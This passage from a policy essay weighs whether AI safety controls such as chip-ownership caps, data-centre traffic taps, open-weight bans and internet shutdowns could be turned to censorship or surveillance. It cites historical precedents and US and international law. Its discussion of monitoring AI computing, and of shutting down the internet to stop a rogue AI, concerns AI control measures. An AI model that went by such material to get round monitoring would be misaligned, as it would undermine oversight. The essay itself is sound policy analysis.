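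Russia is a clearer case. In 2012, it set up a national blacklist of websites, which supporters said would protect children from sexual abuse images and from material that encouraged drug use or suicide. A second law, passed in December 2013 and enforced by the same regulator, let prosecutors have sites blocked without a court order for calling for riots or unauthorised protests. In March 2014, internet providers had to block three opposition news sites, including Grani.ru and one run by the former chess champion Garry Kasparov. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2020 that the blocks violated freedom of expression. Any law that makes internet providers block AI services on command would create much the same blocking system. A chip cap is only distantly comparable, because it gives the state no list of websites or means of blocking them.

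An American case is closer to the worry about AI monitoring. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and the messages of Americans who write to them end up in the same databases. A court opinion released in May 2023 showed that the FBI had searched these databases for 133 people arrested around the racial-justice protests of 2020 and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Government reviewers found that most of these searches broke the rules. The FBI didn't need a new law to run them, because the data already existed and its staff could search it.

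British police searched phone records for journalists' sources under a law that ministers had defended as a tool against terrorism and serious crime. An official watchdog reported in 2015 that 19 police forces had made more than 600 applications for this purpose in three years. The government then required police to ask a judge first. Publicity and the legal change made the abuse harder to repeat.

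The nearest precedent for hardware is a Romanian decree of 1983 that required people to register their typewriters with the police and supply a sample of the type, so that the authorities could trace anonymous leaflets. The decree shows that a state can control speech by registering machines, though it isn't an example of function creep, because controlling dissent was its purpose from the start. Police could use a type sample to identify a text's author, but they couldn't tell what someone generates with an RTX 5090 from a record that the person owns one.

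These cases prove that function creep happens in democracies as well as dictatorships, but not that it is inevitable. Britain and the United States, for example, have registered cars for a century without using the registers to control what drivers publish. A list of abuses also can't show how often officials abuse their powers, because people remember the powers that were abused and rarely count the others.

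How easily officials could use an AI control for censorship or surveillance depends on the information or power it gives them. A cap on chip ownership gives inspectors a count of chips. Location checks could identify the users of exported hardware, including foreign newspapers or opposition groups that run their own servers. A remote off switch for a data centre would let a government threaten any company that uses it. A government that wanted to monitor its critics would benefit most from access to people's conversations with AI.

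The Commerce Department already stretched export law in this direction when it used the law against Claude Fable 5. Its stated aim was national security, so the case doesn't show a safety power being turned against speech, but it does suggest that officials in a hurry will use whatever power is available.

### Burdens that remain when motives are good

The side-effects objection applies even if nobody lies or later abuses a power. Its most developed version appears in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, an essay by thedavidsj, a specialist in AI computing who took a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls. He criticises the common argument that slowing AI trades a small delay for a large gain in safety. He argues that whether this is true depends on how governments slow it.

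He starts from the comparison of AI chips to uranium that supporters of chip controls often make. In large quantities, uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can watch the fuel and the power stations without monitoring what people do with the electricity. AI chips are general-purpose, so the same chip can serve medical research, a newspaper's archive or a dangerous training run. An inspector has to look at the computing itself to tell these apart.

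Monitoring would be less intrusive if a device could detect only dangerous uses and reveal nothing else. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model being trained, so that inspectors could later check the developer's account of the work. Thedavidsj spent months looking for a mechanism that would identify excessively risky uses while preserving privacy for nearly everyone else, and concluded that there probably wasn't one.

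He infers from this that strict control of the world's computing would intrude on all people and industries and give great power to whoever ran it. He considers this especially dangerous when democracies are weakening, because an abusive government could use the system to make its rule permanent. He thinks the controls would likely create a significantly greater risk than the one they are meant to prevent, and that permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction. He does accept some export controls and know-your-customer checks.

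His technical claim deserves weight because he has relevant experience and looked for the opposite result. But one expert's failed search doesn't prove that no method exists, and other researchers are working on ways to check how a data centre uses its chips without exposing models, code or customer data. The equipment for this is far from ready. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that Plan A's assessment lists many essential verification systems that don't exist yet, and core work that is behind schedule or hasn't started.

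Governments can also avoid some of the problem by using size as a rough substitute for danger. Under MIRI's limit, for example, nobody would have to examine what a gamer's computer is doing. A size limit catches harmless large projects and misses dangerous small ones, but it spares most people any monitoring. Thedavidsj's argument is therefore strongest against rules for what happens inside large data centres, which handle many people's AI requests, and weaker against a high cap on private hardware. If better algorithms forced governments to keep lowering the cap, the argument would become strong for homes too.

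Andreessen's essay also argues against banning AI to keep it from criminals, in a passage that readers could easily confuse with his remarks on the thought police. Because AI consists of mathematics and code that anyone can learn, he says, stopping it would take a world government that monitored every computer and sent agents in helicopters to seize "rogue GPUs". This claim about what enforcement would require would be a good objection to a total ban on AI, but none of the chip proposals in this debate goes that far, and most would not affect existing home hardware.

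Some readers of Astral Codex Ten raised a more modest version of this objection. One feared that chip limits would mean her husband could never again buy a useful home computer. Another called AI chips "omni-use" because they are improved versions of something billions of people already own. A third replied that governments could restrict the improved versions and leave the ordinary ones alone. That works as long as there is a large performance gap between the two.

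### The dispute over surveillance under Plan A

Plan A brought these arguments together in July 2026. It would have governments locate nearly all the computing used to run AI and fit taps to the optical cables in data centres, so that inspectors could read the traffic as text. A critic on LessWrong welcomed the plan's demand that companies reveal how they train AI but found the surveillance possibilities "quite bad". Plan A predicts that people will use AI for business decisions, engineering and political campaigns, and the critic argued that a government with access to the taps could therefore watch nearly all economic and political activity. The critic compared this to giving the state physical access to every file on everyone's computer.

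The plan's main protection is zero data retention, so a company doesn't store customers' questions or the answers. The critic objected that this protection covers too little. Plan A would cap the computing that serves consumers under a full guarantee at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million could run under a probabilistic guarantee, where companies presumably store some conversations at random, and up to 100 billion would have no guarantee. At these caps, the full guarantee would cover about one millionth of the computing, and the two guarantees together would cover about 0.1%. Only relatively weak models would qualify for the full guarantee.

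The guarantee could cover more conversations than its share of computing suggests. If one H100 running a small model produces 2,000 tokens a second across many users, 100,000 of them would produce 2,000 × 100,000 × 86,400 = 1.7 × 10^13 tokens a day. That is about 2,200 tokens, or roughly 1,600 words, for each of 8 billion people, which is enough for a good deal of private chat. It wouldn't be enough for AI agents that work for hours on someone's business or campaign, and the work of those agents would reveal far more than chat about what people were planning.

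The critic also worried about enforcement. Plan A gives the US and China a strong reason to keep to the limits on AI development, because each could destroy the other's computing capacity if the deal broke down. Neither government would have a comparable reason to honour the privacy rules, so a state could drop them and keep the rest of the deal. The ban on new open-weight models would also prevent people from escaping the monitoring by running an up-to-date model on a machine that nobody else controls.

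Daniel Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would probably be even worse under the other plans his group had considered, apart from Plan S, a much longer halt. Without a deal, he expects a few companies and governments to control the best AI with little public scrutiny. Plan A would spread advanced AI among more companies and countries and let outsiders see how developers train it. He accepted that the US and China could begin with Plan A and move to a more authoritarian version, but argued that every proposed plan carried the same risk. He also conceded that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the open-weight ban and with a much larger share of AI use under zero data retention.

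One risk of the concession is that terrorists could use open-weight models to engineer pandemics. Another participant predicted that they would, and a Plan A author agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but hoped that better defences would prevent the worst outcomes.

Other participants argued about how much would change. One pointed out that the US government can already, in theory, obtain conversations with commercial AI systems, and that very few people run their own models. The critic replied that private options protect even people who don't use them, as strong encryption does. If many ordinary people use encryption, a government can't treat its use as a sign of guilt, and anyone who becomes a target can switch to it. Another participant said that under current law the government generally has to demand records from a company and give a reason, whereas the taps would give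 it access through the hardware.

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander answers the surveillance charge by comparing chip rules to the rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. In the United States, factories that make these drugs and pharmacies that buy them must register, accept inspections and prove that their premises are secure. The rules inconvenience doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax costs about $14 and few people would call the result a dystopia. Alexander expects chip rules to be easier to enforce because chip factories are fewer and belong to larger companies. He contrasts this kind of regulation with the ban on cocaine, which led to no-knock raids and street searches.

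Alexander adds that people already accept more surveillance than Plan A's chip rules would involve. Banks monitor ordinary payments, and the Commerce Department's January 2026 rules require exporters to check their customers. OpenAI monitors conversations. After a mass shooting in Canada in February, the company disclosed that it had banned the killer's account months earlier and that about a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police. Alexander argues that Plan A's zero data retention is the only likely way to end such monitoring.

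The two sides are mostly discussing different parts of the plan. Alexander defends rules on the companies that make chips, buy them in bulk and house them. The critic is worried about government access to what people ask their AI, which registering every chip factory wouldn't require. Both could be right, because the factory rules could be as ordinary as Alexander thinks while access to people's conversations gave the government a new and dangerous power.

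The medicine rules he cites are reassuring about factories, but they partly support the critic on personal records. As he mentions, pharmacies must enter each sale of a controlled drug in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. The database records what individual patients take, and the equivalent for AI would be a log of what individual customers ask. Police have sought such records, and in 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that the Drug Enforcement Administration could enforce demands for records from Oregon's database without the court order that state law required.

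Alexander concedes that the open-weight ban is a real loss of freedom. He worries that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban but leave out the duty to publish research, which is meant to let many companies build comparable AI. His reply that companies already read some chats is a fair point about consistency, but it is a poor reason to give governments direct access too.

Alexander describes the agreement as "trustless" because each government could check the other's chips. Friedman objects that governments would still have to trust inspectors, monitoring hardware and the bodies that settle disputes, and that AI could concentrate even more power in China's ruling party. He also cites Plan A's own estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If that happened, each government might still have the taps on its own territory,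 without foreign inspectors watching how it used them.

### Tests for telling safety from censorship

Since motives are hard to prove, it is more useful to examine a control's design. Five features help to separate a safety measure from a censorship measure:

- Fit to the stated harm. The control should reduce that harm and leave harmless activity alone as far as possible. A bad fit is also the best outward sign of a pretext.
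- Neutrality about content. The rule should apply in the same way to the government's critics and its supporters.
- Court review. A judge should be able to see the government's reasons and reverse the decision, preferably before anyone loses access.
- An expiry date. If a power ends unless lawmakers renew it, they have to ask whether the original danger still exists.
- Published records of use. Outsiders need to know how often officials use a power and on whom. The FBI's improper searches became public through a court opinion, and the British figures came from a watchdog.

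The American telecommunications agency NTIA has suggested that, before changing policy on open-weight models, the government collect evidence of their risks and benefits and compare it with preset thresholds. Setting thresholds first makes it harder for officials to justify a ban they already want for another reason. Companies that oppose limits can also have other motives. In summer 2026, 77 companies and organisations signed a letter against broad or premature restrictions on open-weight models, according to the trade publication ComplexDiscovery. Under NTIA's method, officials would test the signatories' claims in the same way as the government's.

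The table applies the tests to one specific version of each control, because another version could do better or worse.

| Control | Fit to stated harm | Neutral about content? | Court review | Expiry date | Public records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership cap (MIRI's draft) | Partial: misses small clusters | Yes | Left largely to national law | None fixed | Reports go to inspectors |
| Location verification (House text, June 2026) | Good for smuggling, poor for catastrophe | Yes | Limited under export law | None apparent | Government may keep its own |
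| Internet shutdown (section 706) | Poor: probably wouldn't stop the AI | Yes, but it stops all speech | None needed beforehand | Tied to the emergency or war | Public proclamation |
| Open-weight ban (Plan A) | Good for dangerous models, too broad for weak ones | Yes, as to viewpoint | Not worked out | None fixed | Public database of training runs |
| Content removal (Take It Down Act) | Good, but may remove lawful images | No, but the category is narrow | None before removal | None | No public log required |

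A control can pass a test and still be a bad idea. An internet shutdown, for example, treats all opinions alike because it silences everyone, while the Take It Down Act targets one kind of content but leaves almost all other speech alone. The controls do worst in the columns on court review and expiry, and lawmakers could improve both without making most of the controls less effective. The main exception is a shutdown, because a judge might need more time to review it than the emergency allowed.

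Plan A's taps are a separate control, and they pass the first test better than most because monitoring the traffic could reveal someone secretly training a dangerous AI in a registered data centre. Their neutrality would depend on the software that decides which traffic a human sees, and on who could change its settings. To answer the critic, a government could let the taps measure only the amount of traffic and the type of computing it serves, and require a judge's order before anyone read a conversation. An independent body could publish the number of orders each year. The equipment doesn't exist yet, so its designers could still build some of these limits into the hardware.

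## Legal protection for owning computers and publishing code

If a government capped private chip ownership, the outcome of an owner's lawsuit would depend largely on which legal test the judge applied. American courts treat a computer as ordinary property, which legislatures may regulate for almost any sensible reason, but they often treat published code as speech, which gets much stronger protection. In 2025 Montana gave the ownership and use of computers protection close to that of speech, but its law restricts only state agencies and local governments.

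### What Montana's law says

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) defines "computational resources" as any tool, technology, system or infrastructure, digital or analogue, that helps people compute, store, transmit or use data. The definition includes hardware, software, algorithms, networks and cryptography, so it covers gaming cards and downloaded models.

If the state restricts owning or using these things for lawful purposes, the restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The wording comes from strict scrutiny, the test that US courts apply when a law restricts speech because of its content. In a 2006 study of federal rulings, the law professor Adam Winkler found that about 30% of the laws tested this way survived, and only 22% of those that restricted speech.

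The Act describes a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the state cannot achieve by less restrictive means. It gives four examples: requiring operators of AI-run infrastructure to write a risk policy, stopping fraud, protecting people from those who knowingly spread harmful deepfakes, and dealing with nuisances from data centres. Preventing an AI catastrophe isn't among them, but the list is open-ended.

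Two phrases in the Act could narrow the protection a good deal. The Act covers only "lawful purposes", so a state that first outlawed some kind of AI training could argue that nobody has a lawful purpose for it. The Act also refers to restrictions that infringe "fundamental rights to property and free expression", which a court could read either as a description of every limit on computing or as something the owner has to prove first. No court appears to have settled either point.

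A separate section covers critical infrastructure, such as power stations, that an AI system helps to control. The operator must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised standard, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. This duty is light because the operator can write the policy after switching the system on, a plan prepared for federal regulators counts, and the Act sets no penalty and names no agency to read the policy. The final Act does not require a shutdown mechanism or an annual review, although Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026), which urges Michigan to copy the law, says it does. An earlier title of the bill mentioned shutdown capabilities.

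### Whom the Montana law doesn't bind

The Act applies to the state, its counties, cities and towns, and their agencies. It does not restrict private companies, so Nvidia could sell slower cards in Montana and Anthropic could turn a customer away without violating it.

Montana's Act doesn't bind the federal government either. Its definition of a government entity leaves out federal agencies, and under another section, nothing in the Act preempts federal law. Montana couldn't have changed this, because under the US Constitution a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Someone in Montana who mails an RTX 5090 to China faces the same export rules as someone in New York.

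The Act may not firmly bind Montana's own legislature, because legislators can override an old statute by passing a new one. *The Right to Compute*, a newsletter article that favours the law, says lawmakers must now show that they considered less intrusive alternatives. To stop legislators from simply overriding it, the Act declares that the Montana constitution's guarantees of property and free expression already contain the right. If the state's courts agreed, the right would bind lawmakers too. Otherwise, the Act would mostly restrain agencies and local councils.

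### Similar bills elsewhere

Montana appears still to be the only state with such a law.

| State | Measure | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | HB 392, a statute | Through committee; awaiting a House vote in July 2026 |
| New Hampshire | HB 1124, a statute | Passed the House in March 2026, but did not become law |
| New Hampshire | CACR 6, a constitutional amendment | Rejected by the House in January 2026 |
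| South Carolina | H. 4657, a statute | In a House committee in January 2026 |

New Hampshire's votes on a constitutional amendment and a proposed statute came nine weeks apart. A committee opposed the amendment 17 to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *relating to the right to compute*. It would have provided that the right to use computing resources "shall not be infringed". FastDemocracy's *relative to the right to compute* records that a committee recommended the statute 15 to 0 and the House then passed it. Members may have found the statute easier to accept because it would have allowed restrictions for a compelling interest and a later legislature could have repealed it. The statute ended in "interim study", according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). The South Carolina entry comes from the South Carolina General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2025).

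The *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would bind state agencies and local governments but expressly exempts the Ohio General Assembly. Any Ohio bill not passed by the end of December lapses with the two-year session.

The movement grew out of campaigns for access to cryptography and, later, cryptocurrency, according to Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*. Senator Daniel Zolnikov, who sponsored Montana's Act, had already led work on one of the first state laws protecting cryptocurrency mining. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for state legislators, adopted a version close to Montana's in August 2025. Its policy director, Jake Morabito, told New Hampshire legislators that the rule "flips the burden of proof from the citizen to the government" (*Jake Morabito Testimony in New Hampshire*). Supporters who testified in Ohio included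 the state's Chamber of Commerce and Americans for Prosperity (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 392*).

Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, another promoter, makes the fullest case in the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025). He argues that states should punish fraud and harassment but leave general-purpose tools alone, and that builders need assurance that nobody will ban a chip or model merely for being powerful. His examples are less convincing. He cites President Biden's threshold for reporting training runs, but that was a federal rule, which no state law could have stopped. He also says that Britain requires identification before people can use the internet, but British law requires age checks only for pornography and some other harmful material.

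Most of the opposition in Ohio concerns data centres. The Ohio Mayors Alliance's *Data Centers, Local Control, and What’s Next at the Statehouse* (2026) objects that a city would have to show an interest of the highest order to defend a routine zoning condition, and would face expensive lawsuits. Rutschilling's *Interested Party Testimony* (2026), given for an environmental group, points out that the bill doesn't name protection of the local water supply as a compelling interest. The bill does allow for "remediating public nuisances", but a city that waits for a nuisance loses the chance to set conditions before construction.

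Reason Foundation's *Ohio House Bill 392 would clarify the right to compute* (2025) argues, by contrast, that the exceptions leave too much room for regulation. The foundation, a libertarian think tank, fears that lawmakers could use the deepfake exception to punish companies for what users do with their models.

The effect on ordinary AI rules could be larger than either side's examples suggest. Montana's definition of a government action includes any "condition, test, permit, or administrative practice" that restricts the common use of a computer. A state agency that told employers to check their hiring software for bias might have to defend the rule under something like strict scrutiny, which courts normally reserve for censorship and racial classifications. Barkley correctly replies that the state can still regulate if its reason is good enough, but the reasons for many useful consumer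 rules, though good, fall well short of "the highest order".

### A chip as property

The US Constitution explicitly protects gun ownership but does not mention computers. A federal limit on owning computers would normally face only rational-basis review. To overturn it, an owner would have to show that Congress could not reasonably have thought the law served a legitimate purpose, and such challenges rarely succeed.

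Congress would also need constitutional authority to impose such limits. It can regulate interstate commerce, and in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) the Supreme Court held that this power lets it ban marijuana grown at home for personal use, because home growing affects the national market. Graphics cards are much more clearly part of interstate commerce.

The Fifth Amendment helps owners more, since it requires the government to pay for property it takes. The Supreme Court applied this to personal property in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins. But when governments banned bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire faster, federal appeals courts rejected owners' claims for compensation. An owner forced to give up an H100 could cite *Horne*, and the government would cite the bump stock rulings in response. Even if the owner won, the court would usually order compensation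 and leave the cap in force.

### Code as speech

In the early 1990s the US government classed encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. Officials told him he needed an export licence, and in 1995 he sued.

In May 1999, a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled 2 to 1 for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. The case concerned source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence before publication was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission to speak. Courts are very suspicious of such rules, and this one gave officials wide discretion, set no firm deadline and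 did not provide adequate review by a judge.

The case has less authority than people often give it when they cite it as having established that code is speech. The panel stressed that it wasn't holding all software to be expressive, and it left open the status of object code, the machine-readable form. In September 1999 the court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so the opinion never regained the force of precedent.

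Two later appeals court rulings still stand. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that courts must also weigh what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but upheld an order against publishing it because the order targeted the program's function.

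Model weights are harder to classify than either program. Nobody reads them to learn what their author thinks, which makes them look more like object code. But researchers publish weights and study one another's, and developers shape a model's answers by choosing how to train it. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that those choices are editorial decisions like those the Supreme Court protected for social-media companies in 2024. No court appears to have decided whether publishing weights is speech.

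### The California deepfake rulings

Courts have been much clearer about what people make with AI. In July 2024, Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign advert with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. Two months later, California passed two laws on deceptive election content. Kohls sued, as did the satirical site The Babylon Bee and the social network X.

One California law let people sue over deceptive AI-made content about candidates and voting in the months around an election. It exempted satire only if it carried a disclaimer at least as large as any other text on the screen. The plaintiff in *Kohls v. Bonta* said this disclaimer would have filled his whole video. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. He applied strict scrutiny because the law singled out speech by its content. He found that California had a compelling interest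 in honest elections but that the law wasn't narrowly tailored, because the state could have limited it to falsehoods that cause a recognised legal harm, such as voter intimidation, and otherwise relied on people to respond to false content with accurate information.

The other law required large platforms to remove or label such content. Mendez struck it down too, but under Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. That ruling is therefore little help in predicting how courts would apply the First Amendment. As of December 2026, no appeals court appears to have overturned either decision, though a trial court's rulings don't bind other judges.

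TechFreedom expects most current AI proposals, including bans on AI companions for minors, to fail in the same way because they target particular content. A cap on chips doesn't target content, so courts would probably apply a less strict test.

### A hypothetical cap of 16 H100s

Suppose Congress adopts the threshold in MIRI's draft agreement and bars private persons from holding more than 16 H100-equivalents without a licence. A film-maker in Montana who has 20 H100s sues.

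Montana's Act would not help her against a federal law. If a Montana state agency adopted the same cap, the Act's test would apply, and on present evidence the agency would probably lose. It could probably persuade a judge that preventing a catastrophe is a compelling interest, but it would have far more trouble showing that the cap was demonstrably necessary. At the training speed assumed earlier, sixteen H100s would need 5 × 10^26 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) = 7.8 × 10^10 seconds, or about 2,500 years, to match the computing used for Grok 4. A cluster ten times the size would need 250 years. So the agency would have to argue that the danger lies in running or modifying a finished model, and it would need evidence that clusters of this size make the difference. It would also have to explain why it couldn't just ask owners to register, and what the cap would achieve if she could move her chips to Idaho.

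The same evidence would probably be enough for the government to win under the federal property test. Congress needs only a reasonable basis for its concern, and the published warnings about AI would supply one. The government could also answer the question about Idaho better if the cap were national.

The film-maker would do better to argue that the cap restricts speech, since she uses her chips to make films. Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a 'Right to Compute'?*, an opinion article, sets out the argument that if AI helps people produce prose, pictures and video, a cap on AI computation limits how much they can produce. She could cite a 1983 ruling in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. The government would reply that the tax fell on the press alone, while a chip cap applies to everyone.

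If the judge accepted that the cap affected speech, the court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, because the cap is content-neutral. The government would have to show that the cap serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court applied this test in January 2025 when it upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, and it gave considerable weight to the government's predictions about national security. Similar deference would help the government defend the cap.

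| Fact | Favours the cap | Favours the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Danger at this size | Tests show that about 20 H100s can run or modify a model to catastrophic effect | The evidence concerns much larger clusters |
| Grounds for refusing a licence | Technical criteria, a deadline and an appeal to a judge | Officials can consider what she plans to make |
| Other owners | Data centres face limits at least as strict | Data centres are exempt, so the cap removes little risk |
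| Chips she already owns | She may keep them in a monitored building, or the government buys them | She must give them up unpaid |

A court would decide the Montana case on evidence of danger. In the federal case, the grounds for refusing a licence could matter more, because a licence that depended on the content of her films would again face strict scrutiny and the problems in *Bernstein*. How the law treats chips she already owns would mostly affect whether she receives compensation.

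### A ban on downloading open-weight models

Montana's test would apply in much the same way to a state or local ban on downloads, since software is a computational resource. A ban on every open-weight model would almost certainly fail, because it would cover small translation programs. A ban limited to models that tests had shown to give real help with a weapon would have a chance, but the state would have to explain why acting against the companies that release them wasn't enough.

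Under federal law the download ban is more vulnerable than the chip cap, because it stops people from receiving something that others have published. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. If judges treated model weights as speech, a ban on Chinese models for repeating Beijing's views would face strict scrutiny and probably fail. A ban on any model above a measured level of danger, whatever the political content of its output, would be more like the order in *Corley*. If weights aren't speech, the ban needs only a rational basis.

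In the closest case on dangerous knowledge, a federal judge in 1979 stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the courts never settled whether it could block such an article. Anyone defending a download ban would face the same practical problem once copies had spread.

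### The human rights test for limits on the internet

International law has its own test, which covers internet shutdowns and blocking more directly than American property law does. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty in force since 1976, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information through any medium. A government may restrict it only if the restriction meets three conditions:

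- Legality. A public law authorises the restriction and is precise enough for people to know what it allows.
- Necessity. The restriction serves an aim that the treaty recognises, such as national security or public health, and the government needs it to achieve that aim.
- Proportionality. It is the least intrusive measure that would work, and the harm it does isn't excessive for what it achieves.

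In 2020 a West African regional court ruled that Togo had violated freedom of expression by cutting off the internet during protests in 2017, partly because no national law authorised the cuts. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that shutdowns very rarely meet the conditions of necessity and proportionality.

A shutdown to stop a rogue AI would have a more serious aim than Togo's, but it could still fail the tests of legality, necessity and proportionality. It might lack a legal basis in the United States, because emergency powers over communications may not clearly cover the internet or an AI with no country behind it. RAND found that a shutdown probably wouldn't stop the AI, which counts against necessity, and the damage to hospitals and banks counts against proportionality. Disconnecting one infected network for a few hours would have a much better chance of passing all three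 tests.

The treaty lets governments suspend Article 19 in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires, so doubt about whether a shutdown would work would still be relevant. The United States ratified the treaty in 1992 but declared that its courts would not enforce it directly. An American who lost internet service could cite the test when arguing to Congress or the UN, but a claim in a US court would have to rest on the First Amendment.
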